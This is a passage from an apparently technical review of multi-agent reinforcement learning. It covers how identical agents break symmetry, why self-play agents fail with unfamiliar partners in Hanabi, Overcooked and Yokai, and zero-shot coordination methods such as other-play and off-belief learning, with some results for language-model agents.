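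Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured this interference in *HyperMARL*. In a game that rewards different actions, updates that helped one labelled agent tended to change the weights in ways that hurt another. When the network received the labels without any other observations, this conflict almost disappeared and the agents scored higher. Most tasks require observations, so Tessera and colleagues instead use a single shared network to generate a separate set of policy weights for each agent from its label. Across their tests, the resulting agents behaved about as differently from one another as agents trained with separate networks.

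In a simulation, the programmer can label the agents by number, but copies that start up independently have no labels unless an outside system assigns them.

### Different observations and histories

Agents may not need labels if they observe different things. If a shared policy sends each taxi to the nearest passengers, two taxis in different parts of town will usually choose different groups. Gupta and colleagues trained eight pursuers to catch evaders on a grid by surrounding them on four sides, and the pursuers learned to split into teams of four. The pursuers had different index numbers as well as different surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show which allowed them to divide the work.

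Copies can also use their past actions to act differently, once something has made those actions differ. Suppose two agents play the XOR game ten times in a row, and each can tell its own past actions from its partner's. Their shared policy could choose at random until their actions differ, then have each agent repeat its last action. They would lose one round on average and score about 9 out of 10, compared with 5 if they chose at random every round.

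Identical deterministic agents that start in the same state and observe the same things will be in the same state after every step, so they cannot act differently. Patil and colleagues trace this point to Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry deterministically.

### Partly separate weights

Christianos and colleagues propose giving each group of agents its own network, rather than giving one to every agent. Their example is a team of robots running a restaurant. Every cook has to learn to chop ingredients, so it makes sense for the cooks to share what they learn, but they have little in common with the waiters.

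Their method, selective parameter sharing, forms the groups before the main training begins. The agents first take random actions. One network then turns each agent's identity into a short numerical code, and another uses the code, along with the agent's current observation and action, to predict the agent's next observation and reward. The code helps with these predictions only if it captures how the agent's situation differs from the others'. A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes, and each group gets its own network.

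In a warehouse task with sixteen robots of two types, selective sharing scored 32 points, a single network with labels scored 21, and a single network without labels scored about 1. Sixteen separate networks scored only 0.3. Rewards in this task are rare, and agents with separate weights cannot learn from one another's successes.

This method finds differences that the agents already have. Two XOR agents have the same actions, observations and rewards, so it would group them together and give them the same network. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the case of identical agents that need different roles.

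### Acting in sequence

Copies can also act one after the other. If the second agent sees the first agent's choice in the XOR game, it can pick the other action. The joint probability becomes π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁), where the second factor lets the second agent's action depend on the first's.

Fu and colleagues tested four agents that each had to choose a different one of four actions. Agents that acted in sequence learned to use all 24 successful combinations, whereas separate policies settled on just one. Being able to use several solutions also made the sequential agents more flexible in the bridge-crossing task, where the first agent sometimes crossed and sometimes waited, and the second did whichever was needed.

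Acting in sequence takes longer as the team grows, and the agents need to know who goes first. A fixed order would tell them, but it is a form of label. Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents can't settle the order themselves without already having broken the symmetry.

### Random numbers

Randomness can let identical agents act differently, but only if each agent has its own random source. If both XOR agents see a public coin toss, they still have the same input and the same probabilities whichever way it lands, so they still score at most 0.5. A public coin is more useful to agents that already follow different rules, which could use it, for example, to decide which of them picks A. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a common random draw allows patterns of joint behaviour that independent randomising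 cannot produce.

Patil and colleagues have each agent draw its own number and announce it to the others. The agents rank themselves by their numbers, and each takes the role that goes with its rank. A theorem in their paper links success in the n-agent game to the number of random bits that the agents share. If n identical players each generate and broadcast k random bits, their best chance of all picking different actions equals the chance that no two of them generate the same string of bits:

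P = 2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1)…(2ᵏ − n + 1) / 2ᵏⁿ

If all the strings differ, any fixed ordering of the strings ranks the players, and each can take the action assigned to its rank. If two players have the same string, they remain indistinguishable and make the same choice. For two players, P is 0.5 with one bit each, 0.75 with two and 0.999 with ten. The equality assumes that the players have no other source of randomness, such as private coin flips after a tie, which would sometimes lead them to choose differently.

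The method built on this theorem, Diamond Attention, uses attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight a network gives to each piece of information. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and shares it with the team. The network then hides from each agent any information about teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number sees no teammates and the one with the lowest sees all of them. Every agent still sees all the tasks. The agents therefore have different effective inputs even though they share the same parameters. In the XOR game, for instance, the policy could learn to pick A if it sees no teammate and B if it sees one.

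Patil and colleagues compared Diamond Attention with six methods that cannot break the symmetry, and with the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), whose agents act in a fixed sequence. They tested each policy both by always taking the most probable action and by sampling actions according to their probabilities. The table gives success rates in that order.

| Method | 2 agents, 2 actions | 3 agents, 3 actions | Trained with 2 agents and 3 actions, tested with 3 agents |
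|---|---|---|---|
| Six comparison methods | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| MAT | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Diamond Attention without hiding teammates | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

The six comparison methods scored the maximum the arithmetic allows, 2!/2² and 3!/3³, when they sampled and zero when they didn't. Diamond Attention solved both games when trained on them directly. But a policy trained with two agents failed completely when it had to control three, doing worse than random choice. This is probably because training with two agents never required a third role, so the extra agent always duplicated one of the others. With five agents and five actions, training failed even with extra rewards to guide it. Random play earns a reward less than 4% of the time in that game, so the learner has few rewards to learn from.

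The method transferred better to richer tasks. Patil and colleagues trained it with four agents in two simulated worlds, one where agents spread out to cover landmarks and one where they collect food. It still worked with two to eight agents, and did better than the two other methods that can handle a change in team size. But in the food task, the version that hid no teammates did about as well. Food reappears in random places, which already gives the agents different observations.

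They also trained it on a StarCraft battle with five units on each side and tested it, without further training, on one with eight. It won 49.7% of the larger battles, but none when it hid no teammates or when ordinary random noise replaced the ranking. With the ranking, however, the policy won only 83% of the battles it had trained on, while the other versions won them all. StarCraft units usually see different things, so this is not a clean test of symmetry breaking. Training with a changing number of visible teammates may also have prepared the agents for a larger team.

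Diamond Attention requires every agent to receive all the other agents' random numbers before it acts. Copies that cannot communicate could still draw random numbers, but they would not know how their own ranked against the others.

### Matching and dividing up work

Tessera and colleagues tested the same kinds of agents on two games. The Synchronisation Game rewards identical actions, and the Specialisation Game rewards different ones. Each game lasts ten steps, and agents can see everyone's earlier actions. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

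| Game | Agents | Separate weights | Shared weights | Shared weights with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Agents with shared weights matched perfectly at every team size, while separately trained networks had more difficulty agreeing as the team grew. When the game rewarded different actions instead, the separately trained networks did better. Seeing past actions did not help the shared-weight agents if they had no labels to distinguish them. If they all received the same list of actions, none could identify its own entry.

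Labels helped agents act differently but made matching less reliable, because a network that can treat agents differently has to learn when to treat them the same. Being identical therefore helps copies match each other but makes it harder for them to divide up work, unless a label, an observation, an order of play or a random number distinguishes them. The same limit applies to copies of a language model that receive identical text, except that random sampling may lead them to different answers.

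## What happens when self-play agents meet partners they did not train with?

A self-play agent and its training partner develop their habits together, and a new partner may not share them. When researchers pair the agent with a partner it did not train with, the score usually falls. In some tasks it falls to zero or below, and in a few it hardly changes. Most of these measurements come from Hanabi, the simulated kitchens of OvercookedV2 and a newer test called Yokai.

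### Hanabi

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi models that scored 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. They trained another twelve that also had to predict whether a card was playable, could be discarded or was still unknown. These models scored 24.09 in self-play, hardly more than the first group, but 17.65 in cross-play, so the self-play scores alone would not have revealed the difference between the groups.

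Hu and colleagues also found that a self-play bot can play fairly well with agents from other training runs but poorly with people. They asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game each with a leading self-play bot. The bot averaged 9.15 with them, compared with 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. The teams with people lost all three lives in 85% of their games, though Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points when this happened.

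Forkel and colleagues trained a more recent baseline with independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations and treats the other players as part of its surroundings. They used a low entropy bonus and did four training runs for each size of game, except the five-player game, which had five.

| Players | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
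| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

Forkel and colleagues define cross-play as play in which every player comes from a different training run, so no two players in a four-player game have trained together. An average score of 0.31 means that at least two-thirds of the games ended with no points. A larger entropy bonus removed most of the gap, so these figures reflect a common way of training, not a fixed limit.

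Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, retested four of Forkel and colleagues' two-player agents and got nearly the same scores, 24.53 in self-play and 15.63 in cross-play. They also paired the agents with bots that play more like people. The agents averaged 13.60 with bots trained on records of games between people. With a bot that follows written conventions used by human players, the agents averaged only 3.96, although that bot scores 21.05 with itself. Chirra and colleagues gave no points for games in which the team lost all its lives, so the 3.96 average isn't directly comparable with the 9.15 from the board game club.

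### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by plain self-play in each of six OvercookedV2 kitchens, where some agents can't see which recipe to cook. The kitchens differ in what helps those agents.

| Kitchen | What helps an agent that can't see the recipe | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | A button that reveals the recipe but costs points | 154 | −55 |
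| Grounded Coordination, ring | The same button | 164 | −12 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | A signal when a delivery is correct | 145 | −81 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | The same signal | 194 | −30 |
| Demo Cook, simple | Only what the partner does, such as which ingredient it puts in the pot | 172 | 36 |
| Demo Cook, wide | The same | 195 | 40 |

In four of the six kitchens, agents from different runs averaged below 0, the score two agents would get by standing still, because agents can lose points for wrong dishes and button presses. The Demo Cook kitchens had the best cross-play scores, perhaps because an ingredient in the pot indicates the recipe more directly than an ingredient on a counter does.

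### Yokai

In Hanabi, agents can now score almost as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own, at least when researchers choose the training method for this purpose. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder test, based on a cooperative card game. In its smallest version, two players start with a square of nine face-down cards in three colours and win if they arrange the cards so that those of each colour touch one another.

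A player's turn has several steps:

- Look at two cards without showing them to the partner.
- Move one card, keeping all nine cards connected along their sides.
- Turn over one of the team's four hint cards, or place one that is already face up on a card in the layout.

A hint card shows one or two colours to suggest the colour of the card underneath. The rules don't require the hint to be true. Once a card has a hint on it, players can no longer look at it or move it.

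A player can begin a turn by ending the game instead of looking at cards. If the colours are correctly grouped, the team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one face up but not yet placed. It also gains a point for each correct hint on the table and loses one for each wrong hint. A team that uses all four hints correctly and never stops early earns only 4 points, while the theoretical maximum is 20. But if a player ends the game before the colours are grouped, the team earns none of these points.

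To do well, players have to infer what they haven't seen. If a player looks at two cards and puts one next to the other, the partner can guess that the cards are the same colour. Pairs can also develop arbitrary habits, such as always collecting cards of a certain colour in the same part of the table.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve pairs on an easier version of the task, in which agents could still see the colours of cards they had already looked at. The pairs averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. In self-play, they ended 89% of games early and were right to do so 92% of the time, but in cross-play they ended only 35% early and were right half the time. With three players, the average score fell from 7.8 in self-play to 0.2 in cross-play, where almost no games ended early and successfully.

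As a rough comparison, five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games, although they had to remember the cards themselves. They ended 65% of the games early and were right every time.

### What goes wrong in play

Hu and colleagues give an example of a hint that two Hanabi agents interpreted differently. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play its second card, which could cost the team a life. The hint would have been useful in self-play, so neither agent's policy is faulty in itself.

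In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues saw agents stop moving or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish. A person would probably try something else after a few wrong deliveries. These agents' weights are fixed after training, so losing points doesn't update them. Their networks can remember earlier events in the current game, but their training partners nearly always followed the same conventions they did, so training rarely rewarded recovering from a misunderstanding.

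Agents can also fail with new partners when there is no code to misread. In the game where Bob names an animal based on whether the lit bulb is odd or even, he can always find the answer, whichever button Alice presses. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped the partners, the new pairs did badly. Each Bob had learned what to do only for the bulbs his own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

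To test how much this unfamiliarity matters in a larger task, Gessler and colleagues returned to the original Overcooked, where both agents can see everything. They let agents from different runs play together and saved every tenth position. Each self-play pair then continued its ordinary training, but started its games from these saved positions. Agents still never trained with a partner from another run, so they could not agree on conventions with one. The table shows the three kitchens where ordinary training had left a large gap.

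| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Varied starting positions: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Most cross-play losses in the original game therefore seem to come from positions the agents never learned to handle. A partner can create such a position just by moving a little differently or putting a plate on an unusual counter.

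The same training helped much less in OvercookedV2. It raised the cross-play score only from −81 to −55 in the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen and made no real difference in the ring-shaped Grounded Coordination kitchen. Agents in OvercookedV2 need to know what a partner's signals mean, and they don't learn what another pair's signals mean by practicing in more positions. The simple Demo Cook kitchen was an exception, where the score rose from 36 to 112.

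Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the colours of the cards from the internal state of a Yokai agent's network during self-play, then applied it to games with partners from other runs. The classifier was less accurate in those games, which suggests that the agents kept track of the cards less well with an unfamiliar partner. Part of the drop could also have occurred because the classifier was trained only on self-play games.

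### What an average can hide

A cross-play score is usually an average over many pairs, and it may not describe any of them. An average of 15 in two-player Hanabi could come from every pair scoring about 15 points, or from roughly 60% of pairs playing almost perfectly and the rest scoring nothing. One would expect the second case if training runs settle on a few different conventions, since two agents will do well if their conventions happen to match and badly if they don't.

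Hu and colleagues' second group of twelve Hanabi models shows how much a single model can matter. Their average cross-play score of 17.65 rises to 21.09 if the worst model is left out. Each model takes part in one-sixth of the pairings, so the worst one must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven:

6 × 17.65 − 5 × 21.09 = 0.45

Eleven of the twelve agents could mostly play with one another, but the twelfth could play with none of them. It had simply learned to play differently, and its self-play score would not have shown this.

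Gessler and colleagues found a similar mixture in Counter Circuit. Some pairs from different runs scored as well as pairs that had trained together, but many scored poorly and some failed completely. Their scores averaged 59, with a standard deviation of 57. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) reports that cross-play scores in Yokai also tend to cluster around several values. The agents had trained with other-play, a method meant to prevent arbitrary conventions, so some incompatibility can remain even with this method. The paper recommends training enough runs to find all the clusters.

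The distribution of results across pairs matters more than the average to anyone who has to rely on such an agent, because two agents that will work together for a long time are a single pair, which may coordinate well or badly.

### Human partners and Diplomacy

Researchers had noticed the problem before these tests existed. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the original research version of Overcooked to test whether self-play agents could cooperate with people. They suspected that the success of self-play in competitive games was misleading, and used two small examples to explain why.

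An agent that expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistakes, but it may lose a lot from a partner's. In the competitive example, the agent chooses the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses the move that will earn 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

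Carroll and colleagues made about 16 recordings of people playing together in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate them. They kept one set of these imitations for testing and paired their agents with it. The self-play agents did very well with themselves but much worse with the imitated humans, where they struggled to do even as well as another imitation. The imitated humans' slower play explains only part of this drop, since an agent trained with the test partner itself scored much higher.

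The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. In most kitchens, people scored higher with an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human play than with a self-play agent, and the difference was significant in some of them.

If most of the cross-play gap in these kitchens comes from unfamiliar positions, as Gessler and colleagues' later experiment suggests, the self-play agents may have failed with people mainly because people did unexpected things, and less because people followed different conventions. The experiment used only AI partners. However, Gessler and colleagues also played with Carroll and colleagues' published agents themselves, and found that if a player left plates on several counters, the agents might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. The agents trained with imitated humans had similar trouble.

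In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with agents trained by six methods. A method that varies both the partners and the kitchens during training produced the best results. The experiment did not include plain self-play in a single kitchen, so it can't show whether that method's disadvantage with people has changed since 2019.

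Diplomacy is only partly cooperative, since its seven players compete for control of Europe but usually need one another's support to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used self-play, without human games, to train an agent for the version in which players cannot talk. The agent became better than the best humans in a two-player variant, which is zero-sum. In the full game, its style of play did not fit with that of agents whose training had started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman level in the seven-player game. The difference between the two games is expected in theory, because optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games but not necessarily in games with more players.

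### Driving policies that did well with strangers

Self-play agents sometimes perform well outside their training group. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulation, using only self-play and no human data. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks. Some of the tests placed it in recordings of real traffic, among human drivers it had not encountered in training.

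Several differences from Hanabi could explain this success. A single network drove every vehicle, but the simulator varied each vehicle's type, size and weighting of different goals, so the policy had to deal with many styles of driving among its own copies. An ordinary Hanabi agent encounters only one style of play at any stage of its training. The policy also drove an enormous distance in training and encountered far more situations than most self-play agents do, which should reduce the trouble with unfamiliar positions that Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked.

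The driving task also leaves less to convention. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that an agent that has learned to drive only among cars on one side of the road may struggle among cars on the other. But when the road map marks the direction of each lane, agents from separate training runs have no reason to choose different sides. Drivers can also see most of what they need to know about one another, whereas Hanabi players must use signals to learn about their own cards. Some Overcooked kitchens also leave less to convention, including Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. In Asymmetric Advantages, agents averaged 278 points both with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

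Finally, the tests may require less coordination from the policy. Recorded drivers don't react to it, so it can pass by predicting their movements and keeping out of their way, without establishing shared conventions as two Hanabi players must. Comparing driving with Hanabi can't show which of these differences matters most, but the driving result shows that self-play doesn't always produce agents that can work only with the partners they trained with.

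### Success with copies and success with strangers

A high self-play score is weak evidence that an agent can coordinate in general. Hu and colleagues' two groups of Hanabi models scored almost the same in self-play, but one scored seven times as high as the other in cross-play. Testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed this difference.

Low cross-play scores are not evidence that copies will fail with each other. The agents that averaged 0.31 points with strangers in four-player Hanabi averaged 24.59 with their training partners, with whom their conventions worked as intended. An agent with very unusual conventions may even be an excellent partner for its own copies, because only the copies need to understand them.

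How well copies of an agent coordinate depends on whether they meet in conditions like those of their training. In the original Overcooked, an unfamiliar partner often did harm simply by leading the agent into positions it had never seen. Other changes, such as a person rearranging the kitchen, could also create unfamiliar positions. Two copies would still share the conventions they learned in training, but they would be equally unprepared for those positions.

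## Can agents from separate runs be made to coordinate?

Agents from separate training runs often fail to coordinate because each run makes the same arbitrary choices differently. One remedy is to change the training so that it stops rewarding such choices. Hu and colleagues frame this as a problem for several designers who each build an agent without knowing what task it will face. The designers can agree beforehand on a training method, but not on what their agents will learn. Researchers call success at this zero-shot coordination, because the agents have to work together the first time they meet.

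### Other-play

Hu and colleagues propose other-play, a modified form of self-play. In ordinary self-play, an agent's partner breaks every tie the same way the agent does. Other-play picks a random symmetry of the task for each agent at the start of every training game and uses it to relabel what that agent sees and does. In Hanabi, a card that looks red to one agent may look blue to its partner. The rule "a red hint means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner sees a hint about a different colour.

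If φ is again a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, other-play looks for the policy with the highest average score against relabelled versions of itself:

J_OP(π) = average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the ten-lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine levers worth 1.0 and leaves the tenth, worth 0.9, alone. Suppose a policy picks the tenth lever with probability q. Its other-play score is:

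J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

A policy that always picks an ordinary lever scores only 0.11, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Always picking the tenth lever gives the highest score, 0.9. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents learned to pick the tenth, and still earned 0.9 when paired with agents from other runs.

The proof that other-play prepares agents for strangers is short. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so J(π₁, φ(π₂)) equals J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)) for any relabelling ψ. Now average over every ψ and φ. For a fixed ψ, the combination ψφ runs through all the relabellings exactly once as φ does, so it acts as an independent random relabelling χ:

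average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = average of J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂))

The right-hand side is the expected score of two separately trained agents that have each broken the symmetries at random. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. Their argument assumes that the options have no names, so a training method can't favour one version of a policy over its relabelled versions. The most it can do is find the policy whose versions work best together.

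Other-play can't create agreement when the task has no distinct option for agents to agree on. For example, if the only options are two equal levers, every policy has an other-play score of exactly 0.5.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to the two groups of models described earlier. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32 in one group and from 17.65 to 22.07 in the other, while self-play scores stayed at about 24. Other-play also improved results with human partners. The board game players who had averaged 9.15 points with a self-play bot averaged 15.75 with an other-play bot, and they lost all their lives in 45% of games rather than 85%. Each of the 20 decks was used for one game with each bot, and the other-play bot did better on 15 decks and worse on three.

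### Ties that other-play leaves

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that only one policy has the highest other-play score. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

The levers are interchangeable, so the agents can only pick at random in the first round, and they match half the time. After a match, they can both repeat the lever they just pulled or both switch to the other one, and either rule guarantees a point in the second round. After a mismatch, they pick at random again. Both rules therefore have an average score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the highest that other-play can reach.

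If one run learns to repeat and another learns to switch, a mixed pair will average −0.5 and will always fail in the second round after matching in the first. Relabelling can't prevent this, because "repeat your last lever" means the same thing whatever the levers are called. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties between equally good strategies may explain why Hu and colleagues' first group of other-play agents still scored more than 8 points lower with strangers than with their own partners. Wolski and colleagues reported clusters of incompatible Yokai agents after other-play training, as one would expect from such ties.

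Treutlein and colleagues propose that every designer rank the tied policies in the same way. Each designer trains several policies by other-play and records the games they play. A program replaces the labels in each record with numbers in order of first appearance, so the first lever to appear becomes 0, the next new one 1, and so on. A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each record into a number, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average. Designers who use the same random weights tend to keep compatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method is optimal for the problem as they formalise it. In their experiments, choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the maximum.

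They nevertheless argue that the fix relies on the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out, because the designers would be agreeing on random weights that have nothing to do with the task. A preference for simple rules would be easier to defend, and it would favour repeating over switching.

Sometimes none of the policies tied for the best other-play score is sensible. In another of their lever games, the two agents have slightly different tasks, and the tied policies have one particular agent change levers after a mismatch, though the choice of agent is arbitrary. Having both agents pick again at random would be more natural, but it scores lower, so other-play never learns it and no tie-breaking rule can select it. Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers share only general ideas about training, and no random seeds, parameters or code. They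 admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### What shared labels make possible

The assumption that options have no shared names fits cases where designers work separately. One company's software may number the levers from the left and another's from the right, in which case agreeing to "pull lever 3" would not help the two programs coordinate.

Copies of one trained policy don't have this difficulty. If the policy has learned to pull lever 3 and both copies see the same numbering, they will match every time and earn the full 1.0, even though the choice was arbitrary. Copies also share the seeds, parameters and code that Treutlein and colleagues want to keep designers from sharing. Much of the research on zero-shot coordination therefore addresses a problem that copies don't have.

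Copies of one model can also fail to coordinate if their inputs carry different labels. If each copy sees its own random numbering of the nine ordinary levers, "pull lever 3" will match only one time in nine. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a similar game with five equal levers, numbered differently for each player. Over ten rounds, two instances of GPT-5.2 matched 7.2 times on average and two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast matched 6.1 times, compared with two matches expected from random picks. The instances evidently settled on a lever during play, but having the same weights didn't let them match from the start.

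Names can also help strangers coordinate, if the names mean something to both. Hu and colleagues mention a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people lose each other in New York and must each guess where the other will go. A famous landmark is a good guess because both know it is famous. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents start without such knowledge, but language models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing.

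### Off-belief learning and the Cat and Dog game

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on those symmetries. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) instead change what agents infer from each other's actions. Their Cat and Dog game shows how this works.

Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, on her side of a wall. Bob can't see it. Alice moves once, and then Bob does unless she has ended the game. Unlike the numbered bulbs in the earlier animal-guessing game, the light here has no fixed meaning. Hayler and colleagues give these payoffs, which both players share:

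| Player | Choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | End the game | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess the animal correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

A pair that trains together can agree that "on" means cat and earn 10 points every time. A pair that agrees on the opposite code does equally well. If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, they lose 10 points every time. Alice's safe choice is to remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob earn 10, for a total of 5.

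An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets earlier moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but expects all later moves to come from π₁, the policy it is learning. If π₀ chooses at random, Bob learns nothing from the light, since a random Alice is as likely to turn it on for a cat as for a dog. A guess is worth 0 on average and ending the game is worth 0.5, so he ends it. If the wall is gone, Bob can see the animal and guesses correctly. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so she removes the wall, which is worth 5 to her, compared with 1 for ending the game and 0.5 for signalling.

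It matters that the agents treat only past moves as random. If Alice expected Bob's next move to be random too, she would think he might guess wrongly even when he could see the animal. His three options would average about 0.17 points, so removing the wall would seem to lose nearly 5 points. She would end the game for 1 point instead. Hu and colleagues make this criticism of older methods that train an agent as the best response to a random partner.

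Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy once π₀ and the small amount of randomness in the agents' choices are fixed. The example shows why. The rules and π₀ determine what Bob's options are worth, which determines his move. His move then determines what Alice's options are worth. Conventions arise in self-play because one agent's habit makes the same habit worthwhile for the other, and that never happens here.

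An agent trained against a random π₀ uses only what the rules guarantee to be true. In Hanabi, such agents scored 20.92 points in self-play. The best agents earn about 24, so conventions account for only the last few points. Training can continue in levels, with each level's policy serving as π₀ for the next. A level 2 agent assumes its partner gives hints for a reason, so it can infer more from them. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, four separately trained level 4 agents scored 24.12 with themselves and 23.76 with one another.

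The method has drawbacks. It needs a simulator that can replay games with different hidden cards, and separate training for each level. It did less well in Yokai, where level 4 agents averaged 4.5 points in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play. Hayler and colleagues add that it can discard useful information. Alice and Bob could work out a code over many rounds, but Bob would never learn it if he treated every past signal as random.

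### Strong entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same policy. They also show that this policy treats interchangeable options alike, so it can't give red a meaning that it doesn't give blue. They didn't have to specify the symmetries for the program.

A policy trained this way may act too randomly to score well, so Forkel and colleagues have it always take its most probable action after training. In their three-action game, where the third action safely earns 1 point, a bonus of 1.2 produces a policy that picks the third action about 44% of the time and the others about 28% each. Two such agents average about 0.69 points. If each always takes its most probable action, they earn 1 point every time.

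In Hanabi, a bonus with a weight of only 0.05 made agents from separate runs compatible. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, these agents scored 24.48 with themselves and 24.43 with agents from other runs, better than the more complicated methods. But with bots trained on records of human games, they averaged only 11.64, compared with 13.60 for agents trained with the usual small bonus. The 13.60 figure is less certain because those agents varied a lot.

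Agreement between runs shows that a method reaches the same policy each time, but not that anyone else would play that way. The entropy bonus still allows conventions that treat all colours alike, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", and every run may learn the same one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. The entropy agents do extremely well with agents from other runs of their own algorithm, but poorly with partners that learned from people.

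A strong bonus doesn't work for every task either. In Yokai, a higher bonus raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1, but this was well below the self-play score of 7.5. Forkel and colleagues report that a bonus strong enough to make all the Yokai runs agree produced an extremely poor policy.

### Training with a population

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners so that it gets used to variety. The results depend on who the partners are. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the partners all come from self-play, an agent in the ten-lever game will learn to choose at random among the nine ordinary levers. It has no reason to try the 0.9 lever because none of its partners ever pulls it. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi while developing other-play, but it didn't produce high cross-play scores. In OvercookedV2, agents trained with Fictitious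 Co-Play, which uses a varied pool of self-play partners, scored between 1 and 46 points in cross-play, and their self-play scores were low too.

### Language models that chose clashing conventions

Language models can read a description of a task and reason about what a stranger would do, so they might find the safe option without special training. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games, including Cat and Dog. They told the models to aim for a high score and explained that their partners would be independently developed agents.

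Some models acted as players, choosing one move at a time. Five others (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each wrote six programs per game. Each program could play both roles, and the model wrote it in a single attempt without testing it. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog, where removing the wall guarantees 5.

| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
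|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |

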